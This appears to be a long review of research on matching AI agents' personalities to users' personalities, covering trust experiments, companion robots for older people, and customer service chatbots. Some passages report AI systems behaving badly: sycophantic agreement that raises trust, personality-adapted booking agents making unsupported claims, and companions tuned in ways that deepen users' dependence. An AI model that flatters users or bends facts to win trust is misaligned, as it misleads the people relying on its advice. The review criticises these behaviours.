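A user might score 4 on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, 3 on emotional stability and 2 on extraversion. An agent with every trait set to medium differs from this user by one point on four traits, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the alignment is 1 − 2/8.94 = .78. With every trait set to high, the squared differences add up to 16 and the alignment is .55. With every trait set to low, they add up to 32 and the alignment is .37.

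The formula favours the medium agent. No user can be more than two points away from it on any trait, so its alignment never falls below .50, while a low or high agent can score 0. A medium agent will therefore look fairly well matched to almost all users, even if it doesn't adapt to them.

### Mixed results since the 1990s

In the original 1995 test of similarity-attraction, Nass and colleagues needed only minimal cues to make a desktop computer seem dominant or submissive. Nass and Lee tested synthetic voices in 2000. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) reports that people preferred voices with a personality like their own, even when personality had nothing to do with what the voice was saying. Rahman and Desai note that the effect was weaker with text.

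An experiment by Isbister and Nass provided some of the early evidence against the similarity hypothesis, which Nass had done most to establish. Users preferred characters whose personality cues were consistent with one another, but they tended to favour a character that complemented them over one that resembled them.

Later results are just as mixed. Braun and colleagues found in 2019 that drivers liked and trusted a car's voice assistant more when its personality matched theirs than when it did not. In *An Exploratory Study Toward the Preferred Conversational Style for Compatible Virtual Agents*, Shamekhi, Czerwinski and colleagues ran an experiment with 102 people and found that they preferred agents with their own conversational style. However, an agent can copy a user's style without knowing the user's traits. Rahman and Desai describe an advising chatbot that was matched to users on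 three traits, of which only extraversion made much difference.

Spagnolli and Gamberini (2025), in *Similarity attracts, or does it?*, found no link between users' engagement with a text-based health assistant and how similar its personality was to their own. Participants used several versions of the assistant that differed in linguistic style, and rated each version's personality, their own personality and how engaging they found the assistant. Spagnolli and Gamberini question whether a better experience can justify matching's "high privacy toll".

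One reason for the conflict may be that people differ in whether they want an agent like themselves. In *Do We Really Like Robots that Match our Personality?*, Craenen, Deshmukh and colleagues had 30 people watch 45 robot gestures and rate the robot's personality and their general impression of it. The more similar the robot seemed to them, the more 15 of the people liked it and the less nine of them did. The other six showed no significant correlation either way. Matching the agent to every user in such a group would please half of them but put off almost a third.

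### A thousand debates with GPT-5

Eder and colleagues ran a much larger test on a representative sample of 1,000 UK adults. Participants completed the BFI-2's extraversion scale and gave their views on one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. They then discussed the topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model instructed to be extraverted or introverted and, independently, to argue for or against a motion on the topic. Participants learned of these instructions only afterwards. They rated statements such as "I can trust the chatbot" from 1 to 5.

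Average trust did not differ significantly between the extraverted version (3.42) and the introverted one (3.37). The table shows how trust depended on the pairing. Its figures follow from the regression coefficients that Eder and colleagues report, and apply to users one point from the middle of the extraversion or opinion scale.

| User | Trust in the version like the user | Trust in the opposite version |
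|---|---|---|
| Extravert | 3.39 | 3.56 |
| Introvert | 3.17 | 3.47 |
| In favour of the motion | 3.66 | 3.18 |
| Against the motion | 3.67 | 3.08 |

A shared opinion raised trust by about half a point, but a shared personality was associated with slightly lower trust. When Eder and colleagues analysed both together, the standardised effect on trust was .22 for a shared opinion and −.07 for a shared personality. The agent's and user's opinions together explained only 4.9 per cent of the variance in trust, and their extraversion explained 0.9 per cent.

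The personality effect came entirely from the introverted version, since introverts and extraverts trusted the extraverted one about equally. For each additional point of extraversion, users gave the introverted version 0.19 points more for trust, 0.18 for competence, 0.24 for satisfaction and 0.26 for warmth. (Eder and colleagues label these figures r, but they match the slopes in their regression tables and are not correlations.)

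Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts struggled to keep a debate going with a reserved partner, while extraverts could carry the conversation themselves. They also suggest that people have come to see outgoing assistants as normal. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and the introverted version may also have been a little less agreeable. Whatever the reason, a designer who gave introverts an introverted agent to gain their trust would have reduced it.

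How persuasive participants found the model was a poor guide to how much they changed their opinions. They found it more persuasive when it agreed with them, but changed their opinions more when it disagreed. Some of that change may be a statistical artefact, because people who give strong answers once tend to give milder ones the next time. The model's personality did not affect how much their opinions changed.

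### A day trip to New York

At first sight, matching worked better in Rahman and Desai's experiment. They gave 150 adults in the United States up to ten minutes to plan a one-day trip to New York with a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot led them through choices such as a neighbourhood, activities and transport, then produced an itinerary. All five of its personality traits were set to low for fifty participants, medium for another fifty and high for the rest, and it did not adapt to its user. The researchers calculated alignment from a 20-statement questionnaire that participants had filled in before the chat.

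| | Low agent | Medium agent | High agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median alignment with users | .30 | .72 | .54 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to adopt (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |

The medium agent scored significantly better than the low one on these four ratings and on two others, likeability and how human the agent seemed. It scored significantly better than the high agent only on intelligence and likeability, so its lead over the high agent in trust may be due to chance. Participants described the low agent as "a little flat", and one compared the high agent to "a teenage cheerleader".

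Closer alignment also correlated with better ratings on all six measures, including trust (.29) and likeability (.30). Rahman and Desai conclude that alignment "contributes meaningfully to user experience" and recommend that agents start from a medium personality and then adapt.

### Was it the match or the moderate agent?

The correlation alone doesn't show that users prefer agents similar to themselves, because the medium agent was both the best liked and, partly because of the formula, the closest to its users. If people simply prefer a moderate agent, alignment will correlate with their ratings even if nobody cares about similarity. Rahman and Desai also sorted participants into three groups by their pattern of mismatches, but these groups largely matched which agent the participants had used. In the "well-aligned" group, 77 per cent had used the medium agent, and in the "globally misaligned"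 group, 98 per cent had used the low one.

Rahman and Desai ran a fairer test by accounting for which agent each person used, and most of the effect of alignment disappeared. Alignment explained an additional 2.5 per cent of the variance in trust, 1.8 per cent in perceived intelligence and 0.9 per cent in likeability. The additional variance was statistically significant only for trust, with a p-value of .049, just below the usual limit of .05. The coefficients for trust (.084) and perceived intelligence (.076) both missed that limit. One borderline result among several outcomes is weak evidence, but as Rahman and Desai say, 150 people are too few to detect a small effect reliably, so matching may still have had one.

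The results for the high and low agents are another hint that similarity wasn't driving the ratings. The two agents' median alignments differ by .24, more than the .18 between the medium and high agents. Similarity should therefore have put the high agent clearly ahead of the low one, but no measure differed significantly between them.

The best evidence for matching comes from 39 people who differed from their agent mainly in extraversion. Among them, alignment with the agent's personality correlated at .41 with trust. Almost all had used the "high" agent, which had the top score on every trait, so the choice of agent can explain little of this correlation. But the people closest to that agent were therefore the most agreeable, outgoing and emotionally stable, and such people may trust any chatbot more. To rule this out, researchers would have to give similar people an agent with the opposite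 personality, as Eder and colleagues did for extraversion.

The data also give little reason to match some traits before others. Rahman and Desai recommend concentrating on extraversion and emotional stability, but the correlation between trust and the size of the mismatch was about −.2 for openness and agreeableness as well.

Once the effect of the agent is removed, the two experiments conflict much less. The remaining differences may come from how the researchers designed them:

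- Eder and colleagues had no moderate agent, so they could not have found that people prefer one.
- Rahman and Desai changed all five traits together. Their low agent was not only quiet but also low in agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and few people want such a travel planner, whatever their own personality.
- A debate needs somebody to keep it going, which may be why a reserved partner bothered introverts. The travel chatbot always had a next step to propose.

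Both experiments lasted one short session, and supporters of matching could reply that rapport takes longer. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for that view. Ninety people recalled five moments from the past week and rated messages encouraging exercise that a language model wrote for those moments. The model had their Big Five scores for some of the messages but not others. Having the scores made no detectable difference to the ratings of individual messages. However, people who saw a higher proportion of personality-informed messages rated the messages overall as more personalised and appropriate.

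That pattern would fit a benefit that builds gradually, but the evidence for such a benefit is indirect. The proportion depended on when the model classified a message as suitable, not on random assignment. Participants also rated the messages in retrospect, so no relationship had time to develop.

### One agreeable, moderate personality for everybody

The alternative is to give every user the same personality, which requires no inference. The New York experiment suggests that a moderate personality suits most people fairly well. Experiments with robots suggest that it should also be agreeable.

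Nardelli, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2025), in *Designing Empathetic Companions*, had 28 people each hold three five-minute conversations with Navel, a humanoid robot. The robot had a different personality each time, expressed through its language, gaze, gestures and voice volume. Participants trusted the agreeable versions more than the disagreeable ones on all four measures: how capable, ethical, sincere and reliable the robot seemed. Conscientiousness affected only how capable it seemed. Extraversion, the trait designers most often match, had no effect on trust.

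In *Robots with Attitudes*, Becker, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) had 63 people play a drawing game with a robot that tried to guess what they were sketching. The agreeable robot gave a thumbs-up when it guessed correctly, while the disagreeable one made snide remarks and covered its face with its hand when it guessed wrong. People rated the agreeable robot 3.80 out of 5 for likeability and the disagreeable one 2.48, and they felt safer with the agreeable robot. But they were no more motivated with it and did no better at the game. It guessed an average of 6.6 of their 12 drawings, compared with 6.4 for the disagreeable robot.

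Both experiments compared a pleasant robot with an unpleasant one. They show that rudeness does harm, but not that making a polite agent more agreeable helps. Some users found the high agent in New York exhausting, which is a reason not to try. A sensible starting point is an agent that is clearly friendly and otherwise moderate.

The agent also has to keep an agreeable manner separate from agreement about facts. A language model that tells users what they want to hear is sycophantic, and Rahman and Desai link this habit to high agreeableness. If Ines insists that the fault lies in the cable outside when the tests point to her router, a good agent stays patient and explains what the tests show. Eder and colleagues found that agreeing with users raises trust, so sycophancy is tempting for a company that measures success by trust ratings.

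Matching is much less promising when the agent has to infer the user's personality. The largest experiment did not find that matching raises trust, but suppose that a correct match raises it by a certain amount and an incorrect one lowers it by the same amount. An ordinary help chatbot that sorts users at the median would place about 537 in every thousand correctly and 463 incorrectly, so the average gain would be (537 − 463)/1,000, or about 7 per cent of what perfect matching would achieve. A chatbot that spent the whole conversation probing for personality would place 646 correctly and reach 29 per cent.

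Adapting badly to a user can also be worse than not adapting. Hofer and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot that imitated users' language but had no coherent personality did worse than one that did not adapt.

A fixed personality won't suit everyone, but users can say what they want. Rahman and Desai suggest offering styles such as "concise", "warm" and "structured", or letting people tell the agent that it is too outgoing. Ines could choose "concise" with one tap, and the company would learn how she likes her instructions without estimating her neuroticism.

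None of these experiments compared a matched agent directly with a fixed one that was both friendly and moderate. A company that wants to justify inferring users' personalities should run that comparison, because doing better than a deliberately extreme or rude agent isn't enough to justify it. The test should use inferred scores, not questionnaire scores, and include a third group of users who choose the agent's style themselves.

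### When more trust is good for the user

Trust in these experiments is a feeling users report, and it can rise without the agent getting better. Eder and colleagues used the same model throughout, yet a shared opinion changed trust by half a point. In New York, the medium agent earned the most trust, but 41 of its 50 users finished their plan in time, compared with 44 for the low agent and 45 for the high one. These small differences are probably due to chance, but they give no sign that the most trusted agent was also the most effective.

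A simple calculation shows when additional trust helps. Suppose that an agent's advice is right with probability p and that users can't tell good advice from bad. Following good advice gains them g, and following bad advice costs them c. If greater trust leads a user to follow one more piece of advice, its average value to that user is

pg − (1 − p)c.

If a chatbot's advice is right 95 per cent of the time, extra trust helps unless the harm from a wrong answer is more than 19 times the benefit of a right one. If the advice is right 70 per cent of the time, the limit is only 2.3 times. For Ines, a mistake may mean restarting her router for nothing, so trusting the chatbot slightly too much does little harm. Someone asking which medicines are safe to take together could lose far more from one wrong answer than they would gain from many right ones.

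An agent that gets every fact right may still not deserve trust, because it may serve somebody else's interests. A sales chatbot that matches its personality to the user's might do this, as might an agent that tailors persuasive messages to its users.

Rahman and Desai call personality alignment a "trust slider" and suggest turning it down in areas such as health and finance to keep users sceptical. Eder and colleagues mention other safeguards that have somewhat reduced overreliance, such as delaying the AI's recommendation or showing it only when the user asks for it.

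An assessor can test whether an adaptation produces deserved trust by including some wrong answers in a trial. If users of the adapted agent accept more of the correct advice than users of the unadapted one, but no more of the wrong advice, the adaptation has helped them. If they accept more of both, it has only made them less careful, and the calculation above shows whether that is acceptable. A questionnaire can't distinguish these cases, because users would report more trust in both.

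Trust also affects what people reveal. Rahman and Desai report that a 2020 study of shopping chatbots by Gnewuch, Yu and Maedche found that customers disclosed more personal information when the chatbot's dominance (how assertively it communicated) was similar to their own. More disclosure helps when the task needs the information. Ines gets her connection back sooner if she describes the lights on her router and mentions that she moved it yesterday. If the chatbot's familiar manner also leads her to mention that she lives alone and sleeps badly, the repair goes no faster, but the company can use those details to estimate her personality and match the chatbot to her more closely next time.

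## Companions for older people

Older people living alone are the strongest case for personality inference, because a companion robot may talk to the same person every day for months. Some people like a robot that starts conversations, while others find it a nuisance. Someone who never fills in forms or opens a settings menu is left with the designer's defaults unless the robot can infer how talkative, forward or cautious to be.

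Companion robots need to adjust to the people who use them. Some users of ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, were surprised or annoyed when it prompted them several times a day, according to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024). *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) describes other research in which people found such robots too talkative, intrusive or patronising.

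### What daily conversation adds

Daily use also gives a program far better material than a single help chat. Let s be the share of variation in momentary behaviour that comes from differences between people, which Bauditz and colleagues put at 18 to 33 per cent. If the rest varies at random from one moment to the next, lasting differences between people account for a larger share of the variation in an average over n moments, namely

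ns / (1 + (n − 1)s).

When s = .25, the share is .77 for 10 moments and .91 for 30, so a month of daily conversations could be quite good evidence of how someone usually behaves.

The calculation fails when the same cause affects the moments being averaged. A month of grief or a blocked ear shifts a person's behaviour in the same direction every day, so averaging doesn't remove the error.

The average also describes how the person behaves with the robot, which may not be how they behave with friends. Behaviour with the robot is more useful for deciding how often the robot should start a conversation. A program can learn this behaviour directly by recording which prompts the person answers and when, without estimating extraversion. Even if the person dislikes forms, the companion could get a self-report score in about two weeks by reading out one statement a day from the 15-statement version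 of the BFI-2.

### A rehabilitation robot matched to extraversion

Tapus, Ţăpuş and Matarić built a wheeled robot that encourages people recovering from a stroke to exercise, but doesn't touch them (*User—robot personality matching and assistive robot behavior adaptation for post-stroke rehabilitation therapy*, 2008). Its extraverted version was loud and high-pitched and challenged the user ("Concentrate on your exercise!"). The introverted version spoke softly and gave gentle praise. Nineteen people did four tasks with each version, including lifting books onto a shelf, and could stop whenever they liked.

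Extraverts kept going for an average of 8.1 minutes with the extraverted robot and 5.2 with the introverted one. Introverts averaged 7.4 minutes with the introverted robot and 6.1 with the extraverted one.

These are large differences, but the participants were healthy volunteers aged 18 to 30, mostly students, who used their weaker arm. None had had a stroke. Their extraversion scores came from a questionnaire. The robot's personality and coaching style changed together, so extraverts may simply like being challenged, whatever the robot's personality. The speech recogniser sometimes registered breathing or background noise as "stop", which ended some sessions early.

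In a further test, the robot adjusted its behaviour while 12 people aged 19 to 35 moved pencils from one bin to another for 15 minutes. The questionnaire determined which four coaching styles the robot could use with each person. When the robot's count of completed movements fell below a threshold, it tried small changes in its style, distance and speed, and kept those that coincided with more movements. For 11 of the 12 people, it spent the most time in the style they later said they preferred. Tapus and colleagues conclude that such adaptation can improve performance, but the test did not compare the robot with one that did not adapt. The test does show that a robot can find a suitable manner by observing results, with only a rough starting point from the questionnaire.

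The designer has to choose the right result to observe when judging a robot's manner. *Socially assistive robotics for post-stroke rehabilitation* describes a pilot with stroke patients in which some did what the robot prompted but seemed unengaged. Another was so entertained that they led the robot around the room and down a long corridor. A program that counted exercises would have rated the robot's manner as more successful with the patients who seemed unengaged.

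Older people can at least tell introverted and extraverted rob
personalities apart. *MCI older adults' user experience with introverted and extraverted humanoid robot personalities* (Zedda, Manca and colleagues, 2023) found this even among 16 people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a decline in memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia. *Personalities in Humanoid Robots for Cognitive Training of Older Adults* (Zedda, 2023) compared a robot that adapted its personality with one that did not, and found that users were more engaged by the adaptive robot. This comes closest to a direct test, but a robot can vary its manner until the user seems engaged without correctly estimating the user's traits.

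### ElliQ and the 95 per cent

ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, looks a little like a lamp and has a screen. It chats, plays music and games, makes video calls and gives reminders. Broadbent and colleagues say its algorithm personalises suggestions using the user's "learned personality, interests, and behavioral patterns". The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check what "learned personality" means or how much it affects the suggestions.

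Broadbent and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, describe a survey of 278 people who had used the robot for at least 30 days, of whom 173 answered. Eighty per cent of respondents agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, and 74 per cent said their quality of life was better or very much better. The survey had no control group, and respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents. The robot asked the questions itself, which may have encouraged polite answers.

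New York State's Office for the Aging announced in May 2022 that it would give residents more than 800 ElliQ robots for free. According to WAMC (2023), a public radio station, the office's acting director said the programme had reduced loneliness by 95 per cent. ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) describes a pilot with more than 800 people. But Fortune (2023) reported a month later that a little over 300 people had received a robot, and Broadbent and colleagues say the 95 per cent figure came from a sample of 107.

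It is also unclear what fell by 95 per cent. Average loneliness scores may have dropped by that much, which would be extraordinary, or 95 per cent of users may have said they felt less lonely. Intuition Robotics explains the figure in *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024) with usage statistics, such as more than 30 interactions a day on six days a week.

ElliQ may well help people. A woman whose husband of 65 years had died told Fortune she wondered whether she could have got through the following months without it. When she fell and called out, it phoned her neighbour and her daughter. She benefited from company and an emergency call, neither of which requires a personality estimate. None of these evaluations compared ElliQ with a version that had the same functions but did not learn the user's personality.

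### Remembered facts and human replies

Robots that run on large language models can talk about almost anything. In *Between reality and delusion*, Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues (2025) tested one with older adults and found problems more basic than mismatched personalities. The robot interrupted people, repeated itself, kept to superficial talk and gave outdated or wrong information. It used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so a current system should do better on some of these problems.

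In the 2024 workshops, Irfan and colleagues showed the same kind of robot to 28 Swedish speakers aged 66 to 86 and asked what they would want from a companion. When participants talked about personalisation, they mostly meant that the robot should remember things about them. They wanted it to know their grandchildren's names, ask after a brother in hospital and suggest a film they would like.

One man wanted the robot to keep quiet while his friends were visiting and talk the evening over with him afterwards. A robot can't do both using only an extraversion score, because it has to detect whether he has company. But the participants had only watched a two-minute demonstration, and 22 of them lived with a partner, so their wishes may differ from those of people who live alone with a robot.

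The best recent trial of a companion for people living alone used no personality inference. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) randomly assigned 73 lonely people in and around Tokyo to four weeks with or without a small robot called BOCCO emo. Those who completed the trial were 82 on average, and 94 per cent were women. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it, a difference of 3.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). When planning the trial, Murayama and Takase had assumed a meaningful difference would be 7 points.

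Human operators working in shifts wrote the robot's replies to participants. The robot also read out messages from relatives, gave reminders and ran quizzes. Any of these could explain the improvement, as could the attention that comes with joining a trial, because the control group received no service.

Pooled results are weaker. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combined eight randomised trials with 611 participants, not including the Tokyo trial. The agents reduced symptoms of depression slightly, by a quarter of a standard deviation. Only three of the trials measured loneliness. The estimated effect was −0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −2.57 to 1.23, so the true effect could be a large benefit or considerable harm.

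*AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* covers more hopeful results. Six of its nine studies found significantly less loneliness, but that count doesn't show how large each effect was, and not all nine studies were randomised.

The agents that Gou and colleagues reviewed ranged from cognitive training programs to companion robots. In one of the trials, 50 Americans used voice assistant routines for 12 weeks. Shade and colleagues (2025) concluded that engagement and ease of use may depend on traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. This supports the idea that personality affects who benefits, but it doesn't show that a companion would help more people by estimating these traits and adapting to them.

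### One warm assistant for most people

A fixed personality may be enough for many older users. For *Who wants to be nagged by AI?*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) used storyboards with sound to show 70 Americans aged 60 to 83 a fictional voice assistant that explained its reminders and emergency alerts. Half of them heard an agreeable version and half a curt one. The agreeable version's median ratings were 4.25 out of 5 for likeability and 3.75 for trust, compared with 3.40 and 3.35 for the curt one.

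Among people who heard the curt version, more agreeable listeners liked it less (a correlation of −.50). Ratings of the agreeable version did not depend significantly on the listener's agreeableness. A designer who chooses the agreeable version therefore has little reason to estimate the user's agreeableness.

*Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) reports on 140 older adults and adds extraverted and introverted versions of the assistant, which did not differ significantly on any of seven measures. The agreeable version again did better than the curt one on six. This may not be independent confirmation, because the two papers used the same assistant, storyboards and group sizes, and may share participants.

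In the group of 70, the agreeable version's advantage also depended on the situation. It was smaller in emergencies, when people need to hear quickly that, for example, the stove is on. An assistant can adjust its manner in emergencies for every user, whatever their personality.

The preference for warmth has exceptions. *Reflecting the Self* (2026), a study of how older adults rate empathic and cold robots, found that empathic behaviour affected people differently, and recommends fitting a robot's emotional expressiveness to the individual. The storyboards also can't show how people feel after months with a constantly friendly machine. Mathur and colleagues cite earlier work in which older adults' preferences differed between short laboratory sessions and longer use at home.

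### The missing trial

No trial described here isolates the effect of personality inference. A trial that did would give everyone a companion with the same memory, reminders and voice, and randomly assign people to four groups. As in the comparison suggested for matching, one group would have a companion with a fixed, friendly and moderate personality, one would choose the companion's manner by answering a few spoken questions, and one would have a companion that adapts its manner to inferred traits. The fourth group's companion would adapt its manner according to which prompts the person answers, without estimating traits.

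If a companion that inferred traits did better than one with a fixed personality, but no better than one that tracked which prompts the person answered, the benefit would come from adapting and the trait profile would be unnecessary. The trial should last at least six months, because the argument for inference depends on long use. It should measure loneliness, unwanted interruptions and contact with other people.

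It would also have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/d²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes in score. The confidence interval in the Tokyo trial implies a σ of about 5.8. Inference should add less than a whole robot does, so suppose it adds half as much, 1.55 points. Each group then needs about 220 people, or 880 in all, before allowing for dropouts. That is more than the eight pooled trials had between them.

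Researchers would also have to decide how the companion should respond to each trait, and the right response is not obvious. *A Systematic Review of Human and Robot Personality in Health Care* found mixed results for patients' extraversion. In one experiment, the more conscientious people were, the less they liked a sociable robot.

### When illness looks like personality

Ageing changes how people speak and behave, and a program can easily mistake the change for a trait.

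| What the program records | Trait it may infer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers after long pauses | Low extraversion | Hearing loss, pain, low mood or a new medicine |
| Missed tablets and appointments | Low conscientiousness | Memory problems, or reminders the person did not hear |
| The same worried question several times a day | High neuroticism | Forgetting the answer |
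| Refusing new games | Low openness | Poor eyesight or shaky hands |
| Irritable replies | Low agreeableness | A robot that keeps mishearing or interrupting |

Each mistake can lead to the wrong response. A person who can't hear the robot needs it to speak more clearly, but a robot that mistakes her for an introvert will speak less. A person who forgets the robot's answers needs them in writing, and reassuring her as if she were anxious won't help.

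Tools developed on younger people's language add to the problem. An older person may use few exclamation marks or speak formally on the telephone because their generation learned to communicate that way. Newer models may reduce this bias, as GPT-4 did on Facebook posts, but results from typed posts are weak evidence of how well a model would assess an 85-year-old speaking to a robot across the room. Irfan and colleagues put speech recognition accuracy at 70 to 85 per cent for adults in general, so the program may also infer personality from words the person never said.

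Developers can answer part of this objection by testing the estimates on people similar in age and health to the intended users, including some with hearing loss and mild cognitive impairment. They can also have the program compare each person's behavior with their own past behavior. Traits last for years, so a sharp change within a few weeks is a reason to suspect illness or a life event and to keep the trait estimate unchanged.

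### A companion that talks less when it should ask

Suppose Ines's mother, Teresa, is 82, lives alone and has had a companion robot for two months. It prompts her six times a day, and she usually answers five and starts seven conversations herself. Then her sister dies, and Teresa answers half the prompts and rarely starts a conversation. The program, which bases its estimates on the past two weeks, reclassifies her as an introvert and cuts the prompts to two a day.

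| | Prompts per day | Prompts answered | Conversations Teresa starts | Total conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | 6 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| After her sister's death | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| After the robot cuts its prompts | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The total drops again, from five to three, and the program treats this as further evidence of introversion. But Teresa still answers half the prompts and starts two conversations a day, as she did before the cut. The robot caused the second drop by prompting her less, at a time when she may have needed company most.

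Several checks would expose the error. The program could track the share of prompts she answers as well as the total, since a quieter robot doesn't by itself lower the share. It could also go back to six prompts on alternate days for a week. If the total rises to five on those days, the reduced prompting explains the difference. The abrupt drop from 12 to five should also have triggered a warning before any adaptation.

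People can also notice a wrong inference. If the settings screen shows "Fewer conversations since 14 March, because Teresa seems to prefer quiet", Teresa can object. So can her daughter Ines, if Teresa has let her see the settings. Ines knows that her mother ran a choir for thirty years and has just lost her sister, so she may suspect that Teresa is quiet because she is grieving.

The robot should then ask Teresa whether she would like more conversation, less, or a call to her daughter. She may want quiet for a while, and asking lets the robot respect that without recording it as part of her character. Harvard D3, a research institute, suggests that companions check in and propose low-effort activities on days when a person is apathetic or withdrawn, but Teresa's robot did the opposite. A doctor should judge whether she is depressed. Broadbent and colleagues stress that ElliQ is a consumer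 product and isn't intended to diagnose anything.

### Dependence and other people's access

A companion that suits its user well may be harder to give up. WAMC reports that some older New Yorkers consider ElliQ their best friend. The 2026 review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats dependence and the replacement of human contact as documented harms in some groups, though nobody has yet established how common they are in the population.

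Broadbent and colleagues write that "trust" between a user and ElliQ can be classified by how often, how regularly and how deeply the person interacts with it. A dependent user would score highly on all three measures. If a company judges success by such a score and adapts the companion to raise it, the company could increase users' dependence without intending to.

Supporters can reply that many users would otherwise have no one to talk to, and that a robot can bring people together. In the ElliQ survey, 56 per cent of respondents said the robot helped them connect with others. In the four-week Tokyo trial, loneliness fell but participants' contact with friends and relatives did not change significantly. An operator should keep tracking this contact and have the robot suggest phone calls and visits if the contact declines.

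Personality estimates also become riskier when other people can read them. ElliQ's developers have designed a weekly activity report that patients can share with their doctors. Such a report may be useful, but including a trait score could do harm. If a relative or carer reads that an older woman is "low in conscientiousness", they may conclude that she can't manage her own medicines, when in fact she didn't hear the reminders.

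The Swedish participants had similar worries. One imagined a neighbour in a retirement home asking the robot what Karin had just told it, and another said that without safeguards you would "censor yourself all the time". They wanted the robot to recognise who was speaking and to delete things on request.

Carers can help correct mistakes without seeing all the data. Ines needs to see that the robot is talking less and why, but she doesn't need transcripts or a neuroticism score. Teresa should decide separately what her doctor, Ines and the company may see.

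### Consent when capacity changes

In the ElliQ programmes, the privacy policy and terms of service included consent to collecting data and sharing it with partners. An older person may understand such terms when the robot arrives but have forgotten them six months later. Someone with dementia may follow an explanation in the morning but not in the evening. Capacity also depends on the decision. Teresa might be able to say that the robot talks too much long after she has forgotten what a personality profile is and who holds it.

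Consent given once at the start is not enough, so the companion or a member of staff can ask for it again every few months, and sooner after a hospital stay or a marked change in memory. They should ask when the person is alert, cover one thing at a time, and have the person explain in their own words what they are agreeing to. Saying "yes" to a friendly robot is weak evidence of consent, particularly from someone who calls it a friend, so a human should ask about any use of the inferences beyond adjusting the robot's manner.

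People can also plan ahead. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?* describes interviews in Ireland with five people with dementia, four carers and five health professionals. The findings supported using technology that promotes autonomy and lets people with dementia and their carers plan care together. While Teresa still understands the choice, she could record whether the robot may estimate her personality later, who may see the result and who should speak for her.

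People with mild cognitive impairment can still have opinions about companion robots. In *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, Satake and colleagues (2026) asked older people in Britain and Japan for their views. The participants included eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka, according to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*. Participants saw value in companionship but were concerned about privacy and about robots replacing people.

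Carers' consent has limits, because their interests can differ from the user's. A tired relative may prefer a robot that keeps Teresa occupied, or want to know more about her day than she would choose to tell. If she objects to the profiling, even if she can't explain why, the operator should stop it, whatever the carer has signed. If nobody can tell what she would want, the operator can switch off personality inference and delete the estimates. Teresa could still talk with the robot, get reminders and receive messages from her family.

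## Customer service and sales

A customer service agent, unlike a companion robot, often has only one short chat with each person, and the company that runs it usually gains or loses money on the result. The company could use a personality estimate to set the tone and length of replies, word an apology, choose which employee takes a call, or sell something.

### Tone and length of replies

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) tested whether a booking agent does better when it has information about the customer's personality. The customers were language models, each prompted to act out one end of a Big Five trait while booking a hotel or restaurant. The agent received either no information about personality, an instruction to adapt to any signs of personality in the conversation, or a label with the customer's trait. The study covered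 9,000 dialogues with three older models, and two other models judged which agent the customer would find more satisfying.

The agent that adapted to the conversation beat the neutral agent by 60 per cent to 35, with the rest ties. The agent given a label for the customer's personality beat the neutral agent by 57 to 39. Adapting to the conversation beat having the label by 52 to 43, even though the label was always correct and a real program's estimates would not always be. The agent with the label did worst with disagreeable customers, losing to the neutral agent by 68 to 32, because two of the three models answered hostility with hostility.

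An agent could easily read Ines's furious message about her broadband as a sign of her character, and might then be curt with her for the rest of the chat. It would do better to respond to the anger by apologising and starting the repair.

Both kinds of adaptation also made the agent less truthful. On a scale from 1 to 5, truthfulness fell from 4.71 for the neutral agent to 4.61 when it adapted to the conversation and 4.54 when it used the label. The judges marked the agent down for claims about a hotel or restaurant that its database did not support. A company that adjusts tone therefore also has to check the facts in the adjusted replies. The customers were simulated, and few real people display a single trait as plainly as they did.

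A company can also change its chatbot's tone for everybody. In December 2025, the AI platform Agnes randomly gave 9,586 new users either a warm chatbot or a concise, neutral one for 18 days. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of the warm version exchanged 24 per cent more messages and had it produce 12 per cent more files, such as images and slides. But in the first session, warmth made no significant difference to people who arrived with a task to complete, while people who came to chat exchanged 16 per cent more messages with the warm version without producing significantly more files.

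Li and colleagues sorted users by their opening message and suggest fitting the chatbot's manner to the user's purpose. Purpose is much easier to infer than personality. Ines's first message makes it clear that she wants her internet repaired, but gives little evidence of how extraverted she is.

### Apologising after an error

In principle, an agent could reassure a customer high in neuroticism and give a conscientious one a full explanation. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (Hill, Owen and Hough, 2026) also uses the Big Five, but matches the chatbot's apology to its task rather than to the user's personality. A chatbot that makes a mistake while correcting grammar recovers in an organised, polite way (conscientiousness), and one giving emotional support recovers warmly (agreeableness).

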